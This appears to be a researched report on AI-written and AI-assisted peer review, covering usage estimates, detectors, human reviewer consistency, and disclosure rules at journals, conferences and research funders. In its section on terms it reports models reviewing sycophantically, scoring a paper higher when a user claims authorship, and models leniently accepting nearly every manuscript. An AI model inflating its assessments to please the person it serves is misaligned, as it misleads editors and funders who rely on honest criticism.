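# AI-Written Reviews in Science and AI Safety: Disclosure, Independence and Weight

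## How review works and where language models enter it

In peer review, researchers judge each other's work before a journal publishes it, a conference accepts it or a funder pays for it. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, reviewers have increasingly used language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can read a paper and write a review of it. Some reviewers use a model to tidy their English, while others have it write the whole report and then sign it. A few conferences and journals now openly commission reviews from a model, and AI developers can use the same models to review their own safety reports. Scientific institutions are still working out what reviewers must disclose about such use, whether a model's criticism is honest and independent, and how much weight it should carry.

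### Editors, reviewers and area chairs

A journal editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, the reviewers, then reads their reports and decides whether to publish the paper, reject it or ask for a revision. Authors who revise normally have to answer the reports point by point. Journals seldom pay reviewers, and authors seldom learn the reviewers' names.

Computer science publishes mainly through conferences, which review full papers on a fixed schedule and need more layers of people than journals do. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Reviewers read their assigned submissions and recommend a decision. An area chair, usually a more senior researcher, recruits and manages the reviewers for a batch of papers, leads their discussion and writes a separate recommendation.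 Senior area chairs supervise the area chairs and help four program chairs decide which papers to accept. In 2026, ICML had 17,886 reviewers and 1,728 area chairs for 24,661 submissions. Many of the reviewers had to serve, because ICML requires qualified authors to review other people's papers in return for having their own considered.

Reviewers tell authors what is wrong or missing in their work and inform a decision about it, usually through a numerical score. Two reviews can make the same recommendation without sharing a single objection, as Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. The decision seems to depend mostly on the scores. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) fitted a simple statistical model to nine years of decisions at ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, using only each paper's average score,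 the spread of its scores and the year. Given one accepted and one rejected paper at random, the model ranked the accepted one higher about 93% of the time. So a reviewer who raises searching objections but gives a generous score mostly helps the paper get accepted, unless the objections change other reviewers' scores.

### How consistent human reviewers are

Judging model reviewers requires a human baseline, and the best one comes from NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference. In 2014 its program chairs had two independent committees review about a tenth of submissions. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the experiment. One committee accepted 44 papers, and the other accepted 22 of those.

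The 2021 chairs repeated the exercise with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23.0%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. Each committee accepted about 22.7% of papers. If both had picked at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, and each would have rejected 77.3% of the papers the other accepted. Both actual rates were about a third lower. The committees were more consistent about weak papers. Of the papers that one committee rejected, the other accepted only 14.9%.

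Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency to the scores themselves. They split each score into three parts:

score = quality of the paper + habit of the reviewer + this reviewer's opinion of this paper

The middle term accounts for reviewers who mark every paper harshly. Without it, the variance due to quality that all reviewers see (1.28) and the variance due to individual opinion (1.27) were almost equal. So about half of the variation in a typical score reflects a view that the other reviewers do not share.

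More recent years look similar. Huang simulated pairs of committees for ICLR from 2017 to 2025 and estimated that they would disagree on 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend over time. That estimate is probably a little low. When Huang tested the method on the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, excluding withdrawn papers, it estimated 21.9% disagreement, but the real committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers.

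A model isn't a bad reviewer just because it often disagrees with the human verdict, since a second human committee would disagree with that verdict too. Consistency is also weak evidence that a model is a good reviewer. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers according to how many references they contain, and so make matching but wrong decisions. Cortes and Lawrence also found no significant correlation between review scores and later citations among the papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014.

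### Why venues turned to models

The main pressure on peer review is the growing number of submissions. Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. According to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026), the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-26) drew nearly 29,000, about double the year before. It had to triple its program committee to 28,000 people. Hiemstra (2026) gives a figure of 60,000 for ICLR 2027, but this comes from a social media post and should be treated with caution.

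Committees can grow at this rate only by recruiting less experienced people. Verma writes that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors already do much of the work as volunteers. A model is not limited by the time volunteers can spare. Quality is also a growing argument for using models. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found model-written reviews better than strong human ones on every measure they could construct.

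### Where a model can enter

The least visible use of language models in review is private help. A reviewer asks a chatbot to explain a proof, look up related work or polish the prose, but forms the judgement alone. Among reviewers at ICML 2026 who reported using a model, 73.8% had used it to polish their own text and 66.5% to understand the paper. Conferences sometimes provide the help themselves. At ICLR 2025, an automated system commented on reviewers' drafts, and 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews.

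A reviewer can also have the model draft the review and then sign it. Both practices count as AI-assisted review, meaning a review signed by a human who used a model for some of the work. It is hard to draw a line between them. A reviewer who asks a model for a list of the paper's weaknesses, then writes them up in their own words, has handed over much of the judgement, but the text shows little sign of it.

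In a commissioned AI review, by contrast, the venue has a model write the review and labels it as AI-written. AAAI-26 did this for every paper that went to full review, and the medical journal *NEJM AI* uses model reviewers in a "Fast Track" process. Venues may also use models before review begins. ICLR 2026 screened papers this way, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), which adds that conferences rarely make such automation public.

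Authors can get a model's criticism before they submit. In September 2026 the ICLR program chairs offered authors a week's access to a Google tool built on Gemini models. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026), in *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, promised that reviewers and area chairs would never see its comments. After an earlier round at ICML, 35.4% of respondents with theoretical results said the tool had found significant gaps that took over an hour to fix. Authors who use the tool may later learn little new from a model-written review.

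The remaining route is outside publishing. When an AI developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's abilities, tests and risks. The developer can give a language model a draft of the card and the evidence behind it, and ask for objections. There is no editor, and the same company writes the assessment, chooses the reviewer (which it may have trained itself) and decides whether to release the model.

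### How much use there is

*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) gave one of the first estimates of how much peer-review text comes from language models. It treats all the reviews at a conference as a mixture, (1 − α)P + αQ, where P is how often human reviewers use each adjective and Q is how often a model does when it writes reviews. The model's share, α, is the value that best fits the text. The method does not identify which reviews came from a model. One adjective, "meticulous", had become about 35 times as common in reviews at ICLR. The paper estimated that models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of review text at four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, with a higher share in reviews submitted close to the deadline. It found no sign of such modification in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals.

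Those numbers are now out of date. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a classifier on reviews from 2021 and ran it on later ones. It labelled 0.1% of their ICLR 2022 sample as AI-generated, 7.3% for 2024 and 20.0% for 2025. The share for *Nature Communications* reached 12.3% in 2025. All the machine text in the training data came from a single model, so it is unclear how well the classifier detects text from other models.

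The most quoted figure, 21%, comes from *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025). Pangram's detector classified 15,899 reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. Pangram sells the detector, so the result calls for care, although in a control run on reviews from 2022 the detector did not classify any fully human review as fully AI-generated. Shen and Wang's similar figure of 20% is weaker confirmation than it seems, because it covers the previous year's conference and uses a different definition. A detector also cannot establish whether anyone read the paper, since a reviewer may have given the model several pages of notes.

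Survey results on AI use in peer review depend a good deal on whom the survey reaches. IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, found that 32% of respondents had used AI tools in reviewing. *Reviewers increasingly divided on the use of generative AI in peer review* (Holst, 2025) reports that 21% used them for grammar and flow, 13% used them to summarise the manuscript, and 2% uploaded the manuscript and asked for a review. The conclusions of IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* slightly overstate the total as "more than one-third". The sample is also small, since only 348 of the 30,570 researchers invited responded, about 1%. Of those respondents, 57% would be unhappy if a reviewer used AI to write a report on their own paper.

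Frontiers, another publisher, surveyed 1,645 researchers in May and June 2025 and reported a higher figure, with 53% of reviewers using AI tools (*Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace*, 2025).

In a randomised trial, ICML 2026 assigned reviewers either to a rule that allowed limited use of language models or to one that banned it completely. Among surveyed reviewers, 91.5% of those allowed limited use said they had used a model, as did 22.5% of those under the ban. Pangram's detector classed only 52.2% of reviews of papers under the ban as human-written, which suggests more use than reviewers reported. Detector error or the use of grammar checkers, which the ban tolerated, may explain some of the gap, and some reviewers presumably did not admit to using a model.

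These figures show that reviewers commonly use models for some of their work, at least in machine learning. Fewer reviewers have a model write the whole review, but how many do is uncertain. Among IOP's respondents, 2% admit to it, while detectors put the share at ICLR ten times higher.

### Terms

*Disclosure* means telling editors, authors or readers that a reviewer used a model and what the reviewer used it for. ICLR, for instance, required its 2026 reviewers to declare any use of a model and held them responsible for its output.

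*Independence* is the degree to which a reviewer's errors are unrelated to those of the authors and the other reviewers. Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of humans. An objection raised by three models may therefore carry little more weight than one raised by a single model.

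*Leniency* means scores above those of a comparison group, whatever the cause. Verma had six OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 review 137 manuscripts from a conference that accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four of the models accepted nearly all 137.

*Sycophancy* is a narrower term for a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A sycophantic review rates work more favorably than it deserves because that would please someone, as when a model scores a paper higher after the user mentions having written it. High scores alone do not establish sycophancy. Emi found that reviews with more AI text gave higher scores and suggested sycophancy as the explanation, but reviewers who rely on a model may also differ from their colleagues in how carefully they read or which papers they get.

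*Weight* is how much a criticism may influence the decision. The comments ICLR authors received from Google's tool had no weight because nobody who decided on the paper could see them. At AAAI-26, about one in seven of the committee members and chairs who answered a survey said the AI review had changed their evaluation. A model's comments can also gain weight without anyone deciding that they should. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, observes that authors in a standard review cycle must respond to every comment in a report, whether a person or a model wrote it, whereas AAAI-26 authors did not have to answer the labelled AI review point by point. Authors are therefore more obliged to answer a comment that a reviewer pasted in from a chatbot than one from an AI review that the conference openly commissioned.

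## What journals and research funders require reviewers to disclose

An editor who does not know that a model helped with a review cannot take that into account when judging it. Journals and research funders have many rules about what reviewers may do with language models, but fewer about what reviewers must disclose. Some ban models entirely, so reviewers who follow the rules have nothing to disclose. Funders are generally stricter than journals and rarely ask for disclosure.

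### What journals allow

In January 2026 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) added a section on AI to its recommendations, which most medical journals follow. *Use of AI by Reviewers* requires reviewers to follow the journal's policy or ask permission before using AI to help with a review. In *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*, ICMJE tells journals to adopt a policy and make editors, reviewers and authors aware of it.

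Publishers largely agree that reviewers should keep manuscripts out of AI tools. Springer Nature, which publishes the Nature Portfolio journals, asks reviewers not to upload manuscripts, at least while it explores offering safe tools of its own (Springer Nature's *AI use by peer reviewers*). Elsevier updated its rules in August 2026. Its reviewers may use only private tools, meaning tools that do not retain, reuse, share or learn from what users enter (Panda, 2026, *Using AI in peer review with confidence*). They may not enter any part of the manuscript, even into a private tool.

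ICMJE is a little more permissive. It objects to uploads only where nobody can assure confidentiality, and it allows exceptions, but its guidance is inconsistent about who can grant them. Its advice to reviewers refers to permission from the journal, while the general principles in its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* require explicit permission from the authors.

Confidentiality matters less at PREreview, a website where researchers publish reviews of preprints, which are papers that authors post online without waiting for a journal. Even so, *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* (Sansing, 2026) tells reviewers never to give a model an entire preprint and ask it for a review, partly because the text could end up in a model's training data without the authors' consent.

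Publishers differ more over which tasks a model may do. IOP Publishing's *Generative AI (including ChatGPT)* lets reviewers use a model to improve grammar, clarity and structure, and to translate a finished review into English, but not to summarise or evaluate the manuscript or generate references. Elsevier also permits a general literature search, as long as the reviewer reveals no unpublished details. Guanlin Li's *AI Disclosure Without Protection* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis bans reviewers from using AI for reviewing. Li compared the policies of ten publishers, conferences and other bodies in April 2026 and recorded the same ban at Elsevier, which has evidently relaxed its policy since.

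Permission to polish a review with a chatbot is hard to use because Elsevier tells reviewers not to share any text, data, figures or findings from the manuscript, and a useful review is full of such details. If a reviewer writes that the control group in the second experiment was too small to support the claimed effect, then pastes that sentence into a chatbot to improve the English, the reviewer has shared one of the paper's findings. On a strict reading, reviewers could only polish comments that are too general to be much help.

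The rules are clearer about who is responsible for mistakes. ICMJE and the publishers that permit some AI use all hold the human reviewer responsible for the review's content. IOP Publishing extends this to co-reviewers and may disregard some or all of a review if the reviewer misused AI. In practice, only the editor can hold a reviewer to account, because authors rarely learn who reviewed their paper.

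### What reviewers disclose, and to whom

| | Manuscript in an AI tool? | Permitted help | What to disclose | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Only with permission, if confidentiality is uncertain | Set by each journal | Tool and purpose | To the journal |
| Springer Nature | No | No list of tasks | Any AI support in evaluating the paper's claims | In the report |
| Elsevier | No | Language, structure, general literature search | Tool and purpose, except for basic language checks | In the report |
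| IOP Publishing | No | Language and translation | Any language editing or translation | Not specified |
| Taylor & Francis | No | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| PREreview | Never a whole preprint | Help with ideas, structure and language | Anything beyond occasional polishing | Public label and statement |

IOP Publishing asks reviewers to disclose a grammar check, but Elsevier does not. Springer Nature requires disclosure when AI supported the evaluation of the paper's claims, so a reviewer who used it only to correct the English seems to have nothing to declare. Anyone who reviews for several publishers could easily break one of these rules by accident.

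PREreview exempts light AI editing from disclosure because Sansing worries that readers would hold a declaration against reviewers who are not writing in their preferred language. The publishers do not mention this concern. Reviewers who polish or translate an entire review with AI must still declare it, although they are often the people who most need the help. PREreview's alternative is for them to publish in a language they are comfortable with.

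The value of a disclosure also depends on who receives it, because only the editor can directly change how much a comment counts before the journal decides. ICMJE asks reviewers to inform the journal, but it doesn't tell the journal to inform the authors. An editor who knows that a reviewer used a model can ask which comments came from it, check whether another report makes the same points, or invite an extra reviewer. *Responsible use of AI in peer review*, a page on the Embassy of Good Science's research ethics wiki, suggests that editors might also request the prompts and the model's output.

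Springer Nature and Elsevier want reviewers to disclose AI use in the report itself, which editors normally pass on to authors. This gives authors grounds to complain if someone seems to have uploaded their unpublished work to an AI tool, or to ask the editor whether an odd comment is a model's mistake, though they still have to answer the comment.

Readers learn of a model's involvement only where the reviews are public. Some journals, including *Nature Communications*, publish reviewers' reports, so a declaration in a report could reach readers. PREreview has gone furthest, putting an "AI-supported review" label near the top of the page and repeating the declaration below the text so that readers can decide how far to trust the review. Researchers can also compare labelled reviews with others, but neither readers nor researchers can influence a decision that an editor has already made.

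When a reviewer declares AI use, PREreview also places the review in the public domain and leaves it off the reviewer's record at ORCID, a registry that researchers use to get credit for their work. Sansing says the policy should make AI use clear "without being punitive", and argues that PREreview can't accurately credit someone as the author of text that AI generated. But a reviewer who hides AI use keeps the credit unless PREreview finds out and treats the omission as a breach of its code of conduct.

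### How common the rules are

In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) collected the reviewer rules of 111 leading venues from official websites in May 2026 to see how widely policies vary. The venues were 63 highly ranked conferences in AI and related fields, and the eight journals with the highest impact factors in each of six areas of clinical medicine. The researchers sorted the venues into four groups.

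| Policy on reviewers' use of AI | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 13 | 28 |
| Partly allowed | 32 | 18 |
| No policy | 17 | 1 |
| Venue runs its own AI-assisted review | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 63 | 48 |

Medical journals are nearly three times as likely as AI conferences to ban reviewers from using AI (58% against 21%). Among venues that partly permit it, AI conferences mostly specify what language help reviewers may use, while 15 of the 18 medical journals prohibit reviewers from uploading the manuscript. The two venues that run their own AI-assisted review are AAAI-26 and *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging*.

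Fichtl and colleagues link the difference to medicine's more developed publication ethics, especially ICMJE. That explains why nearly every medical journal has a policy, but not why most chose a ban, which ICMJE doesn't require. Concern about confidentiality probably explains the bans better. Journal Metrics, a website for medical authors, describes a 2024 study in which 78 of the top 100 medical journals had guidance on AI in peer review. Of the 46 that prohibited it, 96% cited confidentiality. ICLR reviews papers in public, so a reviewer there has much less confidential material to leak.

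The number of bans also overstates the number of separate decisions, because journals often inherit policies from their publisher. Seven of the 28 medical journals with a ban are *Lancet* titles and five belong to the *JAMA* family. Elsevier, which owns the *Lancet* titles, changed its general rules three months after the survey, so some of these entries may already be out of date. Policies were changing quickly before that too. Journal Metrics cites an analysis which found that 24.5% of high-impact journals revised their rules between March and August 2025.

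Fichtl and colleagues recorded disclosure requirements at only three of the medical journals (the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *Neuro-Oncology*) and at only one of the 26 top-ranked conferences, ICLR. This is probably an undercount, because the survey lists five *Nature Reviews* journals as barring uploads but not as requiring disclosure, even though Springer Nature asks reviewers to declare AI support. Perhaps the survey counted only firm requirements, or the individual journals' pages left the request out. Either way, four months after ICMJE published its recommendation on disclosure, few leading medical journals had made it an explicit rule of their own.

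### Why funders are stricter

A manuscript reports finished work, which the authors may already have posted as a preprint. A grant application describes planned work, so anyone who sees it could try to do that work first. Rejected manuscripts often appear in another journal, but unsuccessful applications usually stay confidential. Applications can also contain personal information and budgets.

Reviewers for the US National Science Foundation (NSF) have the status of special government employees, so the disclosure rules for NSF staff apply to them, and they sign a confidentiality pledge. In its *Notice to Research Community* (2023), NSF treats anything a reviewer enters into a generative AI tool outside the agency's firewall as entering the public domain. It warns that such a leak could expose the agency to legal liability and cause researchers to lose control of their ideas.

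The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) acted first, banning reviewers in June 2023 from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques (NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023)). Some of its reviewers had regarded ChatGPT as a major time saver, according to STM Publishing News' *Science funding agencies say no to using AI for peer review*. They could paste in an application's abstract, aims and research strategy and ask for an evaluation. A group of researchers had warned NIH that letting ChatGPT write grant reviews would set "a dangerous precedent".

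All NIH reviewers must sign an agreement that includes the ban. They also may not put their own critique into an online AI tool, which rules out most polishing with AI. NIH may grant an exception for technology that a reviewer needs for accessibility, but the reviewer must tell the official in charge beforehand. The ban appears to remain in force, since NIH repeated it in July 2025 in *Apply Responsibly*, a notice mainly about applicants, and has not marked the 2023 notice as withdrawn.

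NSF's rule dates from December 2023 and is narrower as written. Reviewers may not upload proposals or review information to any generative AI tool that NSF has not approved. *NSF Restricts Use of AI in Grant Proposal Reviews* (Taylor, 2023) reported that NSF had not approved any when the rule came out. Reviewers may still give a model information that is already public. NSF promised to re-evaluate the rule as the technology changed, but it does not seem to have replaced it.

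The reference to approved tools has caused some confusion. NSF's Office of Inspector General received an allegation that a reviewer had used generative AI to write reviews for a panel. The office closed the case in 2025 without further action but sent NSF a letter about clarifying which tools reviewers could use (*Case Closeout Memorandum*, 2025).

British funders allow a little more. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, lets reviewers and panel members use generative AI only to refine the language of a review. They may not enter any part of an application into an AI tool or use one to summarise or evaluate it. UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* lists possible penalties for misconduct, including a permanent ban on applying for its grants. The medical charity Wellcome also bars reviewers from entering applications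 into AI tools but permits "side tasks" such as checking whether someone has already done similar research (Wellcome's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process*).

The European Research Council (ERC) gives the most detailed reasoning. Its March 2026 guidelines, *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation*, separate confidentiality from a principle called non-delegation, which requires reviewers to understand and judge the proposal themselves. Even a reviewer who runs a model on a personal computer, and so leaks nothing, may not ask it for a summary to save time. Reviewers also may not have a model write a first draft, even if they later revise it. They may use a secure tool to turn their own bullet points into paragraphs if it adds no new judgements, although the ERC would rather have the bullet points.

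The ERC forbids reviewers even to ask a model whether a finished review has missed anything important. Fichtl and colleagues recommend nearly the same use, in which reviewers form their own view first and then look through a model's criticisms for points they missed. The ERC holds that deciding what is important is part of the reviewer's judgement. But a reviewer who considers a suggestion and rejects it has still exercised judgement, and the check might catch a serious error. The stronger argument for the rule is that reviewers who consulted the same model might all add the same objection, and a panel could mistake this for agreement among independent experts.

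Apart from the NIH accessibility exception, none of these five funders asks reviewers in its rules to declare the AI uses it permits, so all sides lack evidence when a dispute arises. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has opened an inquiry into one such dispute. A Polish company applied to the European Innovation Council's Accelerator programme in 2023 but did not win support, according to Digital Watch's *European ombudsman opens probe into AI use in EU funding reviews*. The company alleged that outside experts had used AI systems in a way that made the evaluation unfair.

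*EU Ombudsman probes risks of AI use in funding proposals evaluation* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Anjinho has asked the European Commission and its agency whether evaluators must disclose any use of AI. Without a disclosure rule, an applicant who alleges that an evaluator used AI has little chance of proving it. An evaluator who used no AI, or used it only to correct the English, also has no record to show.

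### Funders' own use of models

Funders allow their own staff more use of AI than they allow reviewers. In a joint statement revised in June 2026, UKRI, Wellcome and five other British organisations said that they may process applications with secure AI tools but do not use generative AI to make funding decisions (Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement*). Wellcome's staff, for example, may use such tools to check whether an application is eligible, but not to assess its quality.

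ARPA-H, a US agency for health research, is piloting the use of secure language models to organise and summarise the short proposals that applicants submit first, while human experts remain responsible for evaluation. The pilot covers a programme on AI-generated research (ARPA-H's *Use of AI tools in IGoR proposal reviews*), and ARPA-H has announced a similar one for a programme on AI in heart care (*Use of AI tools in ADVOCATE proposal reviews*). The ERC would not let a reviewer rely on a summary like this. But ARPA-H has told applicants about the models, which reviewers who privately consult a chatbot usually don't do.

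The Spanish foundation "la Caixa" uses models to pick out applications that are unlikely to succeed, which humans then quickly check before the foundation rejects them. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) cite this practice as a reason to test how well models can judge applications. They had six models score 2,267 applications from four UKRI funding calls held in 2023, two in the social sciences and two in engineering and physical sciences.

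UKRI required the team to work in a secure computing environment with no internet access, so the team couldn't use commercial chatbots, only small and medium-sized models that it could download. Each model scored each application up to ten times, with slightly different instructions, and the team averaged the results. It then compared the models' rankings with those of human reviewers, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

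The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, had a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average score. This looks slightly better than the 0.24 between one reviewer and another, but the comparison is unfair to the humans. An average of several reviewers is less noisy than one reviewer's score and so easier to match. Against individual reviewers, the model managed only 0.19. Thelwall and colleagues also translate the result into pairs of applications. If τ (tau) measures how far two rankings agree on the order of pairs, the share of pairs that both put in the same order is

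(1 + τ) / 2

With τ between 0.15 and 0.22, someone who used the model to pick the better of two applications would match the reviewers' average 57.5–61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The model's scores agreed less with those of the funding panel members, who scored the applications that survived the first stage. Its average correlation with a panel member was 0.14, compared with 0.38 between panel members. Some of the agreement between panel members may come from having read the same reviewers' reports before scoring, which the model had not, so the gap may exaggerate how much better the panel's judgement was.

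Gemma also gave higher scores than the reviewers, and its scores varied less. In the largest call, the reviewers' scores averaged 4.09 on a six-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.83. Gemma's averaged 4.86, with a standard deviation of 0.25. A funder could therefore use Gemma's scores for ranking, but not with a pass mark designed for human reviewers.

These results probably understate what a current model could do. Gemma 3 27B is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and it saw only two sections of each application, while the reviewers saw all of it. An earlier study, *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026), also found weak agreement when it tested similar models on much older applications, for Swedish medical fellowships in 1994. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with the experts' scores and 0.34 with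 each other.

Thelwall and colleagues suggest that models could help identify the weakest applications or replace one reviewer at the first stage, but they don't think models are accurate enough to replace experts on the final panel. They also point out that UKRI largely leaves funding decisions to academics, so if a model took over some of the reviewing, UKRI itself would become responsible for that part of the decision.

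From October 2026, UKRI is introducing eight changes to how it assesses grants, aiming to cut processing times by at least half by 2031. According to its announcement, one change is a planned trial that will compare AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people made. This is a safe way to begin because no applicant can lose a grant as a result. But it only tests whether AI agrees with past decisions, some of which may have been wrong.

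### Does disclosure help?

The strongest criticism of disclosure rules is based on the treatment of authors, who have had to declare their use of AI for longer than reviewers have. Li examined 15 policy documents from ten organisations. Nine of the organisations require authors to disclose AI use and the tenth prohibits AI-generated text, but none explains how a reviewer should interpret a disclosure. Only the publisher Wiley states that using AI to prepare a manuscript is not grounds for rejection, and it does so in its guidelines for authors, which reviewers may never see. No organisation has an appeals process designed for authors who are penalised for disclosing AI use.

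So authors take a risk when they disclose AI use. Li cites a controlled experiment in which people gave manuscripts lower ratings on average, and disagreed more about the ratings, after learning that AI had helped to write them. Authors who keep quiet avoid this penalty, so rational authors learn to disclose less than they should. The available figures fit this argument. In a 2025 survey that Li cites, 17% of mid-career researchers said they had used AI to write part of a paper without disclosing it. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) reports that only 3.3% to 5.7% of authors declared any AI use when they submitted papers to two groups of medical journals, though it adds that the true figures are probably higher.

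Reviewers have similar reasons not to disclose that they used a model. The editor may take the report less seriously, or the authors may complain. Reviewers are also unpaid and usually anonymous, so they gain little from disclosing it. Editors get no more guidance than reviewers do. ICMJE asks for the name of the tool and its purpose, but it doesn't tell editors whether to discount the review, check it or do nothing.

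Li recommends that organisations forbid reviewers to penalise authors for disclosing AI use and let authors complain if they think a disclosure counted against them. Li also recommends that organisations explain how to interpret disclosures and apply that guidance to every type of AI use. Funders already do some of this for applicants. UKRI tells reviewers not to consider or speculate about whether an applicant used AI. Wellcome collects applicants' declarations only for monitoring and keeps them out of the assessment.

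The ban on penalties is difficult to extend to reviewers. A reviewer can judge a paper on its merits whoever or whatever wrote it, but an editor often can't judge a review that way, because the editor asked for it to get an expert opinion on matters the editor can't check. If the reviewer took an objection from a model without checking it, the editor has good reason to give it less weight. Telling editors to ignore the disclosure would remove much of the reason for asking for it. A journal could still promise not to blacklist reviewers who are honest about permitted uses, and to reject individual comments only for a stated reason.

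The main reply to the criticism is that nobody can weigh a model's comments differently from a person's without knowing which reviews contain them. A journal also needs records to find out whether AI-assisted reviews contain more errors, give higher scores or miss different problems. It could withhold these records from the editor handling the paper, as Wellcome withholds applicants' declarations from its reviewers. Reviewers would then have less to fear from disclosing their use of AI, but the editor couldn't use the information.

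This is a good argument for collecting disclosures, but it does not make them reliable. If the most careful reviewers are also the most honest, a journal that compares reviews with and without declared AI use will overestimate the quality of AI-assisted reviews, because the careless ones will be counted among the undeclared. An editor who gives less weight to reviews that declare AI use will also penalise careful reviewers and trust those who hid it. Journals would have to treat a missing declaration as a lack of information, rather than as evidence that the reviewer worked without AI.

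The declarations also need more detail. Elsevier's suggested statement has blanks for the tool's name and the reason for using it, then states that the reviewer checked the result. A reviewer could truthfully write that a model helped "to improve the report" after asking it to correct the punctuation, or after adopting three objections the model raised. To decide how much weight to give an objection, an editor needs to know whether it came from the model and what the reviewer did to check it. None of the journal policies compared here asks reviewers to provide this information for individual comments.

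## Conference rules and a randomised test of them

Conferences have tried a wider range of rules than journals. ICLR already collects much of the detail missing from journals' declarations. Its reviewers who have a model write or edit any part of a review must also submit the assessment they wrote themselves and their exchanges with the model. Other conferences ban models altogether. The best evidence so far of such rules' effects is the randomised trial at ICML 2026, which compared a ban with a more permissive rule.

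### Four kinds of rule

Kim and colleagues, who ran the ICML trial, compared the rules for reviewers at computer science venues and a few general science journals in 2025 and 2026. They found four approaches.

| Rule | What a model may do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No use | Nothing | ICML 2025, AISTATS 2026 (machine learning and statistics), CVPR 2026, ECCV 2026 and ICCV 2025 (computer vision) |
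| Language only | Improve grammar, spelling and clarity | AISTATS 2025, CHI and CSCW (human-computer interaction), FAccT (fairness and accountability) |
| Language and background | Also explain concepts or, at some venues, help check proofs | NeurIPS 2025, ACL Rolling Review (language processing), the journal TMLR |
| Disclosed use | No particular task is off limits, but the reviewer declares the use and answers for the result | ICLR 2026, COLM 2026 (language models) |

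All of these venues expect reviewers to form their own judgement and take responsibility for their reviews. They also restrict which tools reviewers may put a paper into.

As at journals, the usual reason for a ban is confidentiality. ISCA's *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools*, written for a computer architecture conference, add that reviewers are supposed to destroy their copies of submissions, which is hard to enforce once an AI tool has one. AAMAS, a conference on AI agents, also cites confidentiality in its *POLICY on AI-ASSISTED TECHNOLOGIES*. But confidentiality can't explain every ban, because CVPR's 2025 ban included translation and models that reviewers ran on their own computers, where nothing leaks.

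ACM FAccT (2025) described peer review as a dialogue between human reviewers and human authors, and said that having a model write the review breaks an "implicit contract". This objection applies to any tool. In *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, the conference's chairs, Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026), have since lifted a similar ban on generated text in papers, provided authors disclose it, and promised "clearer boundaries" for reviewers.

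Conferences can interpret the same parent policy differently. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) forbids reviewers to upload confidential submissions to outside systems that do not promise to keep them confidential. SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, quotes this rule in its *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools* but tells reviewers not to submit papers to any language model. ISCA refers reviewers to ACM's policies and then forbids all use of language models. A reviewer with secure access to a language model through a university account could use it under ACM's wording but not at either conference.

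Even a ban can leave unclear which uses it covers. AISTATS had its 2026 reviewers confirm on the review form that they, and not a language model, had written the review. Kim and colleagues class the conference's rule as a complete ban, but a reviewer who asked a chatbot to explain a lemma could honestly confirm that they had written the review themselves.

Rules that allow background help have to distinguish the paper from the ideas in it. NeurIPS told its 2025 reviewers not to share submissions with any language model but let them ask one about general concepts, so a reviewer could ask what a martingale is but not paste in the proof that uses one. For 2026, the conference narrowed the ban to "unsanctioned" models, which allows for its own experiment with AI-assisted reviewing (NeurIPS, 2026). The *Reviewer Guidelines* of ICANN, a neural networks conference, allow help with technical material,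 background and grammar. ACL Rolling Review allows tools that check proofs, but reviewers who submit model-generated reviews can be labelled "highly irresponsible" and barred from submitting to the next round.

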